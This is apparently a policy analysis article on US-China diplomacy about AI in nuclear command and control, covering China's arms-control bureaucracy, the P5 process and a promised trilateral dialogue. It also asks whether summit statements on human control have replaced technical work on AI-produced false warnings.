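On paper, responsibility for the subject is clearer in China. The Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control, which deals with nuclear weapons and missiles, is also formally responsible for AI, so its diplomats can connect AI and nuclear weapons in a negotiation. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in Geneva that military AI could affect strategic stability and that weapons should remain under human control.

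The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands China's nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the bodies that supported China's side in the earlier AI talks included the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator. None of these commands nuclear forces. The same article suggests that Beijing treated the talks partly as a pillar of the wider relationship, somewhat as it had treated climate talks, while Washington saw them more as a specialised way to manage risk. If so, Chinese officials could consider a friendly meeting a success when American officials would want the talks to produce a procedure.

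The available evidence about military practice is indirect. According to The Straits Times, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both countries were showing signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. His examples came from American and Israeli strikes on Iran, so the article is evidence that Beijing has noticed how other countries use AI in war, but it does not show what China has built.

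It is not publicly known whether the Central Military Commission has turned the Lima sentence into an order. It is also not known whether Chinese warning centres use learned models, who would approve one, or whether an officer must compare separate sensor reports before alerting the leadership. China may have strict rules on all of this that it has not published, as it generally keeps its nuclear procedures secret. For most of its history as a nuclear power, it is thought to have kept warheads apart from missiles, which would have made an automated launch impossible even without a rule about AI. That safeguard weakens as China keeps more missiles ready to fire, so whatever rules it has about AI become more important.

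### Talks among the five and among the three

The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have met on and off since 2009 in a forum usually called the P5 process. Human control would need agreed definitions, and the forum has produced one set of definitions before, a glossary of nuclear terms published in 2015 in Chinese, English, French and Russian. China led the group that wrote it. The glossary took years and predates the debate on AI in nuclear command, but it shows that these governments can write definitions together.

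They do not appear to have used the forum to produce a common text on AI. The treaty's 2026 review conference could have given all five an agreed starting point, but it ended without a final document, and the wording on AI had reportedly been removed from a later draft. Delegates disagreed about much else, so the failure is weak evidence of their views on AI. Still, it leaves no one with a mandate from the treaty's members to follow up on.

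Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would continue working-level coordination, according to The Korea Times. Officials could use the dialogue to discuss AI in warning systems without reopening the dispute over warhead numbers that has long led China to refuse three-way arms talks. The dialogue has no date yet. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the leaders' words on nuclear war but said "we need much more than rhetoric".

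### Early progress, or statements instead of work?

Kimball's complaint was about disarmament, but it also fits AI in nuclear command. On this view, leaders get credit for repeating that humans are in control without doing the harder work of specifying what that requires. The sequence of agreements gives it some support. In Lima in 2024, the two countries agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed to exchange views on AI in general, and in November, by Bessent's account, they agreed that humans should be involved in major military operations. The two later agreements are broader than the Lima statement but add nothing about nuclear decisions.

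Those who see early progress can answer that two years is not long, since the Incidents at Sea Agreement came in 1972, four years after the United States proposed naval talks to the Soviet Union. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow, but he still expects dialogue to help each side understand the risks. The wider scope could also be useful, because errors that start in intelligence or cyber systems outside NC3 can affect nuclear decisions.

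The comparison with 1968 makes the present talks look further along than they are, though. The navies had a definite problem from the start and sent officers who knew it. No official group is publicly known to be working on false warnings produced or passed on by AI. By that measure, the NC3 branch has not begun its equivalent of those four years.

It is harder to show that the statements *replaced* technical work, because there was so little to replace. The Geneva talks of May 2024 had probably not touched nuclear decisions, and the American measures of late 2024 grew out of older American policy. Nothing suggests that American and Chinese engineers would have met if Biden and Xi had said nothing in Lima. It is plausible that repeating the statements makes the lack of technical work less noticeable, since each summit produces a headline about human control, but nobody has measured this effect.

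The incident channel and the promised military memorandum look like real but early steps towards managing AI accidents in general, since they would create jobs and procedures, not only statements. On nuclear command, the two governments are roughly where they were in Lima. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which gives officials a date to work towards, but there is no public sign of a draft on NC3.
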